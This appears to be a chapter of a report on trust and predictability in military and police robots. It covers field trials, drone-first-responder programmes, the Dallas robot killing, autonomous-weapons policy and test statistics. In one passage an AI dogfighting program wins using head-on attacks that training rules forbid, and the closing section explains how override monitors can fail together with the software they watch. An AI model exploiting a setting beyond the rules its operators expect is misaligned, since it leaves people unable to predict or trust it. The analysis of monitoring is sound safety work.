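This robot had a hidden driver too. For the first group, a researcher studied how each Marine played and then imitated his habits. For the second, the researcher followed a fixed script. When Marines asked to drive the robot themselves, the team told them the remote control was having problems.

The Marines who thought they were training the robot spent significantly more time on the game, but there was no clear difference in trust between the groups. They also did no better or worse at counting blocks. Bad weather had ended the trial early, leaving a sample that Yurkovich and colleagues call substandard. *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (Chagoya, 2020) nevertheless quotes a member of the team as concluding that Marines involved from the start would trust a robot more. That may be true, but this experiment didn't show it. It also couldn't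 show whether training helps at all, because both groups received some.

Even if it works, a robot that has learned one Marine's habits may be harder for the rest of the squad to predict. Suppose the Marine who trained it is wounded and a corporal from another squad takes over. The corporal would already know most of a standard robot's habits, but he would have to learn what the Marine taught this one. Yurkovich and colleagues also point out that people tend to value things they helped to make. A Marine might therefore trust the robot more without being any better at predicting its mistakes.

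In 2020, crews at Fort Carson in Colorado took part in live-fire exercises that paired a crewed vehicle with an armed uncrewed one. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, found that soldiers still did many tasks by hand after substantial training. One possible reason is that the technology was at an early stage and completely new to them. Practice would not answer every objection, either. Government Executive also reports a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, a significant majority of whom were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. Less harm to civilians was among the benefits most likely to persuade them, and they would learn little about that from practicing on a game console.

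The US Army now wants such training to be routine. In October 2026, officials said that soldiers must learn the "new basics" of unmanned systems (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*). The Army also has specialist robotics technicians, and the title of Tucker (2026) describes their work: *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*. Constant adaptation is sensible against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, but it makes the robots harder to get used to.

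### Breaching obstacles

Some jobs are so dangerous that soldiers need little persuading to send a robot. One is breaching, in which combat engineers clear a path through mines and wire so that others can attack. *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army assumes it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach. In June 2026, Oregon National Guard engineers cleared a path through a wire obstacle from under cover, using a heavy-lift drone to carry a live explosive tube to it in gusts of 25 miles per hour.

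A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had tried a larger version at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April, according to *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026). First, a carrier drone brought in two smaller drones for a simulated attack on the enemy's jammers. Five waves of five drones followed, some with simulated weapons and some dropping smoke. Two ground vehicles then brought up 28-pound charges to open the way for the infantry. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, had kept the infantry in reserve. He called the exercise a success and said the robots did what the brigade had wanted them to do.

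The best-documented trials took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. The 20th Engineer Brigade ran them as part of Project Sandhills, and soldiers worked alongside the equipment's manufacturers. The table draws on Allums' *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (2026) and Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026).

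| Job | Machine | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Bring explosives to the obstacle | Ford F-250 pickup with self-driving software | Built the digital route and sent the truck |
| Look for mines | Small drones and image-analysis software | Studied the images and the software's results |
| Fly ahead of the breach | Bumblebee V2 drones launched from a container | Planned the missions |
| Shoot down hostile drones | Truck-mounted turret with a 12-gauge shotgun | Authorised the turret to fire |

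The turret was there because small drones could destroy the trucks before they reached the obstacle. Roaten, in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*, links this concern to the huge number of such drones in Ukraine. According to Biesecker, in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, the turret was the first counter-drone system in the project, which began in late 2022.

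A person still decided whether to fire, at least formally. Allums writes that the counter-drone truck locked on to its targets and shot them down within seconds. As with the Patriot, the person's actual control depended on how many of those seconds they had to decide and what the screen showed. Mistakenly firing a shotgun at a small drone would usually do far less harm than mistakenly firing a Patriot missile, but the shot could still hit a friendly drone or someone nearby.

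Neither Allums nor Axios reports any failures or says how many attempts the trucks made, though two weeks of testing prototypes probably produced some failures. An infantry officer can learn from these accounts that the equipment can work, but not when it is likely to fail.

An earlier round in June focused on securing the data links and networks that the machines need, according to Hernandez (2026) in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*. A photo caption by Fischer (2026), in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*, describes a test from that round of how easily soldiers could use the controls, in which a sergeant "remotely operates an autonomous vehicle". A truck can drive itself on one stretch and be steered by a sergeant on the next, so people nearby would want to know which it was doing.

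Breaching requires a different kind of prediction from walking beside a robot. The infantry wait until the machines have finished, so they need to know whether the path is safe, not whether a truck will swerve left or right. If there are 20 mines in the lane and the software finds each one with 95% reliability, it will find all 20 only 36% of the time, assuming its misses are independent. A soldier who takes 95% as the chance that the lane is clear would badly overestimate its safety. An explosive charge would destroy some of the mines the software missed, but the team would need to know how many, and in what kind of ground.

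The Army is already moving to buy such equipment. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that in July it chose four companies to build prototypes for breaching under enemy fire, with operators out of sight of the vehicles. The Army plans an assessment for early 2027.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Welch reports that ground robots in the war in Ukraine have mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded, but that reports of their use in assaults became more common in the months before June 2026. In rarer cases, Ukrainian forces have used robots to take Russian positions with no infantry nearby.

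Another Modern War Institute article describes an assault by Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. Drones carrying explosives struck first, then a ground robot blew itself up to breach the Russian defences. When a second ground robot approached, the Russian soldiers surrendered to it.

The phrase "surrendered to machines" leaves out the people behind the machines. Welch notes that soldiers reportedly control these systems from miles away, which suggests a good deal of teleoperation, although an operator at that distance may leave some of the driving to software. The assaults don't prove that robots can fight by themselves, and the reports don't support a figure for how much of the work is teleoperated.

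The surrender also depended on how the Russian side expected the robot to behave. A soldier who puts his hands up in front of a robot is counting on it, or its operator, to recognize the surrender and hold fire. If Russian soldiers came to believe that the robots attacked even those who surrendered, fewer would surrender to them.

A unit might use a robot for supply runs even if it doesn't trust the robot very much. On a hypothetical road where one crewed truck in ten is hit, a robot that gets through only seven times in ten is much less reliable than a truck. To deliver 100 loads, the unit would have to send robots out about 143 times, and it would lose about 43 of them if every failed trip destroyed one. Many commanders would still choose the robots because trucks would put drivers at risk. They would not choose the robot for a wounded soldier, who needs it to get through on the first attempt.

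### Drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is developing drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both first flew in 2025. By mid-July 2026, the Air Force had completed its first live-fire test of such an aircraft, using the YFQ-44A, according to *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026).

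A pilot has to direct these drones while flying another aircraft. In a demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to give orders to an MQ-20 drone. Sampson reports that the British company BAE Systems has shown a new helmet display meant to turn the pilot into a one-person command centre, because the company expects the job to grow to include directing swarms of drones. A helmet display lets pilots keep their heads up, but it also puts the drones' messages over their view of the sky.

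Software can fly in ways that pilots don't expect. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, AI programs flew simulated F-16s. The winner beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, relying heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. In the simulator, a collision would have hurt no one. A pilot who assumed that a drone would follow the training rules could badly misjudge where it would go next.

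In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in California. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could stay within safe limits, but weaker evidence about whether a pilot in another aircraft would trust it, because the safety pilots knew the test plan and could turn the software off.

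A pilot flying near a drone may have no time to ask what it is doing. If a drone 300 metres away turns towards a fighter and closes at 100 metres per second, the pilot has three seconds to react. The drone's minimum distance and the direction in which it will break away therefore have to be settled before take-off. The drone could have much more freedom in how it searches for a target 50 kilometres ahead, because an unexpected turn there would not endanger the fighter's crew.

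### What makes troops use a robot

In most of these cases, the robot's usefulness seems to have mattered more than its predictability. The cadets on the long hike could predict what Spot would do but had no use for it. Engineers facing a minefield have a strong reason to use a truck even if they barely know how it behaves, as long as they can stay behind cover. In *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023), Lieutenant General Ross Coffman compared robots to working dogs. He said the robot sometimes gets the soldier into a good position to do what only a person can do, and the soldier sometimes does the same for the robot. The attack platoons and their robot did not help each other in either of these ways.

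Predictability matters more once a team has decided to bring the robot, because the team then has to plan around the robot's weaknesses. A platoon that knows how far away the enemy can hear Spot could leave it behind a ridge until the shooting starts, then call it forward to search the buildings. If Spot were usually quiet but occasionally made a loud noise, the platoon could never risk bringing it near the enemy. A squad leader who knows that Spot hesitates at fallen logs could send it along the track instead, although the enemy might be waiting there.

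Weak radio links are harder to plan around, and soldiers will probably encounter them often. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place with poor or no connectivity. A teleoperated robot behaves much like its driver while the link lasts. When the link drops, the robot may stop or its software may take over, and the soldiers beside it must suddenly adjust to the change. A platoon that has trained only with a good link, or with a researcher at the controls, will have no experience of this.

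## What changes when the robot works beside police officers?

Soldiers and police officers can get used to a robot in training before they have to depend on it, but many of the people a police robot meets have never seen it before. Suspects, victims and bystanders have not been briefed on the robot or agreed to work with it, yet how they act depends on what they expect it to do. A suspect who thinks the robot rolling towards him carries a bomb may shoot at it or jump out of a window.

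A police robot has to be predictable to the public as well as to the officers who work with it. Officers have months to learn how it behaves, but members of the public may have only a few seconds to work out what it will do. They have to go by how it looks and moves, what someone says through its loudspeaker, and what they have heard about police robots. Armies have a similar problem with civilians and with enemies who want to surrender, but the police have a duty to protect nearly everyone the robot encounters, usually including the suspect.

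### A barricaded suspect

In July 2026, a suspect in Chicago shot one person and held two others hostage. As officers tried to break in, the suspect fired through the front door and hit one of them, according to Police1's *Chicago SWAT officer wounded in standoff with barricaded suspect* (2026). Police send robots into buildings largely to spare officers this kind of risk.

A month earlier, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, had followed a wanted man to a house, where he stopped answering their negotiators. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) recounts what they did next:

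1. They flew a small drone through the house and found him in a dark corner of the garage. He did not respond, but he was gripping a large knife.
2. They taped a strong magnet to a drone. The pilot flew it to within inches of him, and the magnet pulled the knife out of his hand.
3. With the knife gone, they established that he was in an altered state of consciousness and was not waiting to ambush them.
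4. A robot dog cleared away heavy debris, and a police dog went in to seize him. He needed treatment for a minor dog bite, and no deputy was hurt.

If the man had been fully awake, with a negotiator talking to him and a relative trapped upstairs, each person would have needed to know something different about the drone.

| Person | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Pilot | How close the drone can get, and how much battery is left |
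| Entry team | Which corners it could not see, and whether it will be in the doorway when they go in |
| Negotiator | When it will move, and what it is carrying |
| Suspect | Whether it is armed, whether anyone can hear him through it, and how to surrender to it |
| Relative upstairs | Whether to stay put or follow it out |
| Neighbours | Whether to keep away from the windows, and whether it is filming them |

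The pilot and the entry team can settle most of this in training, but somebody has to tell the suspect what to expect. If the negotiator has just promised that nobody will come in while they talk, and a drone then flies into the hallway, the suspect may decide that the police were lying, even if every officer outside expected the drone. The negotiator could avoid this by telling him beforehand that a small, unarmed drone will bring a phone to the kitchen door.

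A warning like that also tells an armed man where to aim. The Sacramento deputies feared an ambush, so they had reason not to announce anything. No manual could have prepared people for the magnet, because the team thought of it on the spot. It worked well on a man who was barely aware of it, but a conscious man might have slashed at a drone that came within inches of his hand.

Even with the robots, the deputies also had to decide how much force to use. They sent in a dog after learning that the man was in an altered state, and another team might have chosen differently.

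### Entry and negotiation robots

Most robots that police send into buildings have little autonomy. An officer steers, watches the video and talks through a speaker, though the robot may balance itself or avoid obstacles. Boston Dynamics' *Spot to the Rescue* describes how Los Angeles police sent Spot onto a bus after a report of a man with a gun. Spot retrieved the weapon and the man surrendered. This is the manufacturer's account, and manufacturers are unlikely to publicise calls that went badly.

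There is some independent evidence that such robots help in negotiations. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an earlier trial that found a mobile robot with a camera and siren suitable for hostage negotiation after a police tactical unit had it for five months.

Four-legged robots are still fairly rare in American police forces, according to CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*. In Britain, firearms officers in Nottinghamshire began a 12-week trial of one in training scenarios that could include sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches. Police Professional's *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial ‘revolutionary’ robot dog* reported that the robot could enter service in 2026 if the trial succeeded.

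Some trials have given the robot more to do. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), four Dutch police officers supervised a Spot robot as it searched a mock drug laboratory for hazards by itself. They had about five minutes of instruction and did not know how many hazards there were or how often they would have to step in. Spot can also repeat a route that officers have recorded, for instance through a school, so they know where it will go next. But Boston Dynamics concedes in *Giving First Responders an Advantage with Autowalk* that police will not wait for the robot to finish before they enter during an active shooting.

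Searches for missing people call for a more flexible division of work. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), based on focus groups with five police agencies in Virginia, found that commanders keep moving their limited staff as new reports arrive. It concludes that they need robots that cover more ground without adding coordination work, and software that records why it changed a route. If a robot left for another street with no reason recorded, the commander would not know whether it had finished searching the first one.

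### Patrol robots

Patrol robots can have more autonomy than entry robots because their routes are simple and they rarely need to touch anything. Some follow a set path without supervision and alert a person when they detect something such as an intruder in a closed area. The best-known American model is Knightscope's K5, a wheeled machine that looks a bit like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

New York retired its K5 robot in February 2024 after a two-month trial in the Times Square subway station. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, report that people repeatedly vandalised it and hardly used its emergency button, and that many worried about privacy and surveillance. Passengers may have hesitated to use the button because they could not predict who would answer or how soon an officer would come.

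Knightscope claims that crime reports in Huntington Park, California, fell by 46% when police there used its K5 robot. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari doubt that the robot was responsible. They note that the city's police chief could point to few arrests made because of the robot, although it had helped police investigate vandalism against it. Crime reports can fall for many reasons, and a fair test would compare similar areas with and without a robot.

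Singapore has gone further with patrol robots. Its Xavier robots look for behaviour such as smoking in prohibited areas, then issue warnings and pass information to human officers. The University of Surrey's *Comply or resist?* suggests that Singapore may have adopted such robots first because its citizens trust their government. If so, much of the public's trust in a police robot is trust in whoever deploys it, which fits the earlier point about moral trust in machines.

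### Drones sent to emergency calls

The fastest-growing use is the "drone as first responder", which flies to an emergency call and streams video to officers on their way. Chula Vista in California started the first such programme in 2018. Operators in a control centre flew drones that took off from the roof of the police headquarters. Newer systems keep the drones in docks and automate more of the flight.

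By July 2026, hundreds of American police departments had cleared a necessary hurdle to starting programmes of their own, according to Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. Recent reports give some idea of how the drones are doing:

| City | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Orlando, Florida | More than 900 flights in testing since October |
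| Oceanside, California | Response times for top-priority calls halved in a pilot |
| Sterling Heights, Michigan | Launch in as little as 20 seconds; drones have helped find fleeing suspects |
| Tucson, Arizona | One-year pilot; drones expected within two to three minutes |

These figures come from Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026) and *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026), FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) and Cree's *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (2026). Phoenix announced a joint police and fire programme in December (O'Kelley, 2026, *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes*).

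Response times can be misleading when the first to arrive is a drone with a camera. In Chula Vista, drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, against 6.3 minutes for ground units, but a drone can't stop anyone's bleeding in those 2.4 minutes. Its operator can, however, tell the officers what to expect. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call about a man waving a gun, in which the drone operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers before they got there. Operators also closed nearly a quarter of cases without sending anyone, which spares people an unnecessary encounter with the police.

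An operator can also mistake a phone for a gun, and the officers will then arrive expecting to be shot at. They therefore need to know how sure she is and how good her view was, just as a squad needs to know how likely its scouting robot's assessment of the ford is to be right.

People underneath a drone usually can't tell whether it belongs to the police, or whether it is watching them or filming on its way to somewhere else. Lipton, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that police drone programmes extend surveillance into places patrol officers can't normally reach. Orlando's police chief has answered privacy concerns by saying that safeguards are in place, according to WFTV's *Drones join Orlando Police Department’s response to high-priority calls* (2026). People would find safeguards more reassuring if they could check them. A force could, for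 example, publish the route and purpose of each flight, and keep the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone reaches the scene.

Isaacs and colleagues argue that although police have always been able to follow a suspect in public, digital tracking can build a detailed and permanent record of people's movements, including where they get medical treatment or attend religious services. Their point answers the occasional claim that a drone records only what anyone in public could see. The objection is strongest against keeping and combining the recordings. A force loses little of the drone's value by deleting the video of a traffic accident after a month.

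### What officers think

Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024) studied officers' views of communication robots, which let police talk to someone from a distance. For *Exploring Law Enforcement Officers' Expectations and Attitudes About Communication Robots*, they collected open-ended questionnaires from 37 American officers and held focus groups with 14. The officers were generally sceptical and reported low trust in such robots, but most thought the robots could make police communication more effective.

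A related experiment seems at first to contradict this. Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues, in *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot*, trained 54 officers from four Alabama agencies to drive a small wheeled robot fitted with a screen, cameras, a microphone, a speaker and an arm. They could analyse data from only 37, because the others had not entered the number linking their questionnaires from before and after the training. Average trust afterwards was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, well above the neutral score of 4.

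The two studies come from overlapping teams and may involve the same officers, but their questions differed. On the trust scale, officers rated statements about the robot they had just driven, such as that it was dependable and navigated consistently. An officer could agree with all of these and still not want to use such a robot to talk to a suicidal man on a bridge. The robot was also teleoperated, so driving it well mainly required the officer to predict the effects of her own controls.

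Bordbar and colleagues had no comparison group. They also built the robot and ran the training themselves, which may have made officers more generous in their ratings. Officers' worries about the social influence of robots fell from 4.11 to 3.78 after the training, but this change could be due to chance.

The officers also rated the importance of various features. Two thirds called battery life very important. Only 5% said the same of a humanlike appearance, and 43% called it unimportant. The concern about batteries makes sense for negotiation, because if the screen goes dark mid-conversation, the suspect may think the police have hung up.

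The largest survey, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, covered 1,194 sworn officers in a provincial capital in northern China in May 2025. Each officer watched two 30-second simulated videos of humanoid robots. In one, a friendly-looking robot comforted a girl who had lost her parents. In the other, a robot met a suspicious person in a dark alley, used facial recognition and gathered evidence. After each video, the officers answered the same seven questions about how much they supported such a robot.

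Support averaged 31.5 for the service robot and 32.0 for the crime-fighting one, on a seven-question scale from 7 to 42. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Officers tended to be more supportive if they knew more about AI, had more training in it, felt that their organisation backed its use, or were more confident in their own authority. Together, all the factors in the study explained less than a fifth of the differences in support between officers.

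Officers who already like technology may seek out the training, so the survey does not show that training makes officers trust robots. The researchers sent the survey through police chat groups and could not calculate a response rate or check how well the sample represented the city's police. The officers also judged a video in which the robot did everything right, so their answers show whether they like the idea but not whether they would depend on a robot that sometimes fails.

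### Clearing a building alone

Officers in rural areas sometimes have to search a building for a gunman alone because nobody else is on duty. Stone, Schnieders and colleagues, in *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations*, tested whether a drone would help. Fourteen officers each cleared a one-storey building once with a drone and once without. The building might contain a gunman, a civilian or nobody.

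The drone behaved predictably. It entered a room only when the officer told it to, scanned from left to right and took no more than 40 seconds unless it found someone. When it did, its operator told the officer which side of the room the person was on.

| | Without the drone | With the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to clear the floor | 110 seconds | 216 seconds |
| People missed | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
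| Quality of information (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Time pressure (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 8.1 |

Stone and colleagues conclude that the drone made clearing slower but safer and more accurate. The slowdown is clear, since every officer took longer, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain. If the drone made no difference, a gap at least as large as three misses against one would turn up by chance more than half the time. The more reliable benefits are that officers had better information and felt less rushed, although more people could die during the extra two minutes if a gunman is still shooting.

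Officers, most of whom were unfamiliar with the drone, trusted it moderately (4.7 out of 7). They rated it higher for providing security (5.4) than for reliability (4.3). In a second part of the study, officers watched recorded video from either one drone or three. They were about as accurate with three as with one, but found three more mentally demanding. According to the paper, a swarm would shorten the search, but this is untested because nobody flew one through the building.

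In interviews, officers said they distrusted automated drones mainly because they would lack control over them, and preferred to have a trained officer in charge. That preference makes it harder to use drones to help a lone officer, because a drone with its own pilot requires a second person. Police1 describes a seven-person department whose only officer on duty after midnight sends an 11-pound robot into buildings ahead of him. He has to drive it himself, and while he looks at the screen he isn't watching the doorway. More autonomy would let him watch it, but only if he could predict the robot's behavior well enough to let it work unsupervised.

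### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot and killed five police officers, then held out in a building. After negotiations broke down, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him and detonated them, killing him. It was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. According to Built In, the robot weighed 800 pounds and carried a pound of C4. The police chief, David Brown, said that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger."

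The robot was teleoperated, so nobody could blame an algorithm for the decision to kill. Brown's defence is serious because the gunman had already killed officers and could have killed more. Critics usually reply that the robot let police act without standing in front of him, which also gave them more time to try something else. It is hard to judge from outside how much time they had.

In late 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors approved a policy that would have allowed police to use robots for lethal force, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. After a public backlash, they reversed the decision within days. Police in Oakland had dropped a similar request that October.

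San Francisco voted in public because a 2021 California law requires police to get their local governing body's approval for policies on military-style equipment, which includes robots. North Dakota barred lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but left room for less lethal ones. Rules elsewhere are uneven, and Isaacs and colleagues called American regulation of police robots "anemic" in 2023. Many rules on force also assume that the officer is at the scene and may fear for her life. An officer steering a robot from a van can't claim that fear, though she can still fear for a hostage.

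Some departments set their own limits. Seattle's police say their Spot robot dog cannot carry weapons. CJTTEC recommends that departments wanting a robot dog work with the community to define its purpose and when it may be used, and that they publish the policy.

A firm ban on armed robots would let negotiators truthfully tell any suspect that the robot coming towards him will not hurt him. If police can still use a robot to deliver a bomb in extreme cases, a suspect in such a case has good reason to doubt that promise. A ban would also prevent police from killing a suspect with a robot, as they did in Dallas, and some people will object to giving up that option. Even with a ban, suspects may doubt the promise, because many have heard about Dallas and most have never read a police policy.

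### Does distance reduce force?

The main argument for police robots is that distance gives officers time. Sean Bielat, a former chief executive of the robot maker Endeavor Robotics, has argued that an officer who enters a room with an armed adversary "has no choice except to shoot". An officer watching through a robot's camera can wait, talk or leave. A robot might also bring a less lethal weapon, such as a Taser, close enough to use. In 2022, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a drone that would carry one, then paused the project.

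Critics reply that distance can make it easier to use force. Isaacs and colleagues warn that a person on a screen may come to seem less human, and that responsibility may spread across everyone watching until nobody feels the decision was theirs. They also acknowledge that several officers in a calm room might make a better decision than one frightened officer in a hallway, and say the question needs more study.

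Both sides may be right about different robots. An unarmed robot lets police delay using force, but an armed one also lets them use it at no risk to themselves. The argument that robots give police time and distance therefore supports cameras and loudspeakers much better than weapons.

Accountability becomes less clear as more people and software take part. If a drone's software labels a phone as a gun, the operator passes this on and an officer shoots, the operator and the officer can blame each other or the software. A department could reduce this problem by making one named officer responsible for the robot at the start of every call, and by recording what the software reported and who approved each step. Police Magazine quotes an officer in Greensboro, North Carolina, who says police using a robot must know its "capabilities and limitations". Without that knowledge, the responsible officer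 could be blamed for mistakes she had no way to foresee.

### Should a police robot look human?

Staff shortages are the usual argument for humanoid police robots. Police1 reports that many agencies struggle to hire, and raises the possibility that humanoids could take over non-critical calls, such as routine enquiries. A human shape can also help in buildings designed for people, and might calm a lost child.

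But a human shape can lead people to predict the wrong things. A stabbing victim might expect a humanoid in uniform to stop the bleeding when it can only call for help. A suspect might not know whether it can chase him, or whether running from it counts as running from the police. A box on wheels with a screen creates fewer false expectations, and the Alabama officers' answers suggest that police would lose little by choosing one. If a force wants a humanoid, the robot should look obviously mechanical and announce what it can do before anyone has to depend on it.

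Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that humanoids in Chinese cities are largely symbolic for now, so now is a good time to decide what they should look like, before police forces buy many of them.

### Roboticists who refuse

Some roboticists think no design would make it right to build robots for the police. Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots*, argue that American roboticists should refuse to work with American police altogether. Their argument is about trust. Collaborating with someone makes you vulnerable to them, which is reasonable only if you have good grounds to believe they are disposed to act well. Williams and Haring hold that the record of American policing, including its violence towards Black people and other minorities, gives no such grounds.

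They see three risks in collaborating:

- Police may misuse the robot.
- The partnership may lend respectability to an institution that does not deserve it.
- Students from groups that the police have mistreated may stay away from robotics.

They apply this argument even to bomb disposal. A roboticist who helps a decent lieutenant build a bomb-disposal robot can't be sure what another department will do with it. In 2018, for example, police in Maine used a robot to bomb the home of a mentally ill man. The Dallas robot was also built to dispose of bombs.

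An obvious objection is that refusing to build better entry robots also harms people. Without them, more officers will have to stand at doors like the one in Chicago, and frightened officers sometimes shoot people who pose no threat. Williams and Haring would answer that safer officers may use more force. There seem to be no good studies comparing how often police use force with and without robots, so the question remains open.

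It is also unclear whether refusing to help police would achieve much. Williams and Haring believe that police would struggle to get and use robots without roboticists' help. But they also report that the Pentagon had given police 700 surplus robots by 2016, and that the Sacramento deputies needed only tape and a magnet to give a drone a new use. This improvisation also supports their worry about misuse, because a designer's intentions do little to limit what a robot will later carry.

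A roboticist who rejects a total boycott could still refuse to work with departments that have no published limits on force and surveillance. Williams and Haring would consider this inadequate because they object to policing as an institution, not just to particular departments. For someone who thinks departments differ and can improve, such a refusal would at least give the police a reason to make promises that the public can check.

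## What must be shown before a military robot is deployed?

An army buying a robot also needs claims it can test. No trial could disprove "the robot will behave predictably" unless somebody specifies the behaviour, the conditions, who must be able to predict it and how often they may be wrong. For a vehicle that shields soldiers as they cross a street, the requirement might be that soldiers with eight hours' training can predict its position two seconds ahead to within a metre in 95 trials out of 100, on dry tarmac by day or night.

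Predictability is about what people can foresee, so testers have to record people's forecasts as well as the robot's failures. Suppose a platoon looks at 300 rooms before a robot searches them and marks 47 where it doubts the robot will succeed. The robot fails in 30 rooms, and 27 of those are among the 47. In the other 253 rooms, where the platoon would rely on the robot, it fails three times, or 1.2% of the time. A tester who counted only failures would report a rate of 10%, which is the right figure for a platoon that can't tell which rooms are doubtful.

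### The American directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, so a commander might exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

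Other requirements are easier to turn into tests:

- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- It must finish an attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must find its controls easy to understand. The controls must show what state the weapon is in and give clear steps for turning its functions on and off.
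- After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

The Directive sets no maximum failure rate, so each programme has to choose its own. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Directive exempts some missile defences from this review if people supervise them, but people were supervising the Patriot system when the shootings happened, so supervision alone is weak grounds for an exemption.

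The 2023 version may not last. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the Directive within 90 days, but as of late September the government had not published a new version (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays a Washington Post article).

### What 300 clean trials can prove

If a robot fails in 1% of its runs, the chance that it gets through 300 in a row without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if testers do see 300 clean runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of clean trials, there is a handy approximation:

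highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

To support a failure rate below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. A 1% rate may still be too high, because 40 robots that each search ten rooms a day would average four failures a day. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred runs down the same track, past the same dummies, are closer to one trial repeated 300 times. Most test programmes also get more good weather than bad. Suppose a scouting robot's 300 clean trials were divided like this:

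| Condition | Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear air | 240 | 1.2% |
| Darkness | 40 | 7.2% |
| Rain | 15 | 18% |
| Smoke | 5 | 45% |

The robot has a perfect record in smoke, but it might still fail there almost half the time. The army could run 300 trials in smoke, but it would then have to test the robot in smoke at night, or in smoke and rain. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 trials.

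Simulation lets testers run many trials, but the results are only as accurate as the simulated smoke. Testers need enough live trials to check that the robot fails under the same conditions in the field as in simulation. They also need trials against people playing the enemy, who will make smoke on purpose once they learn that the robot performs poorly in it.

### Limits, overrides and retesting

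The easiest remedy is to restrict the robot to the conditions in which it has done well. Given the record in the table, an army could reasonably approve it for clear days and ban it from smoke. Somebody then has to notice when conditions change, so the restriction must be one that a soldier can check. A corporal can apply "call it back if you can't see the end of the street" more easily than "do not use in reduced visibility", which leaves her to guess what counts as reduced.

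Another remedy is a separate program that monitors the robot and overrides unsafe actions. For example, it might stop the motors at the edge of an approved area, even if the main software commands the robot to keep going. A program with that one job can be simple enough to test far more thoroughly than a learned system that plans routes.

An override is less useful if it fails for the same reasons as the main software. Suppose the main software would steer the robot out of its permitted area once in 100 patrols, and the override fails to stop it one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the robot leaves the area once in 5,000 patrols. But if half of the main software's errors happen because an enemy has jammed satellite navigation, and the override relies on the same signal, it will miss all of those, and the robot will leave the area about once in 200 patrols. Adding a second way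 to measure position might reduce the risk more than running another thousand tests of the override.

An override also works only for dangers it can recognise. It can check a boundary or a speed quite easily, but to prevent an attack on a civilian it would have to identify civilians correctly, which the main software may have failed to do. Stopping isn't always safe, either. A vehicle that halts in the middle of a street leaves the soldiers behind it stuck in the open.

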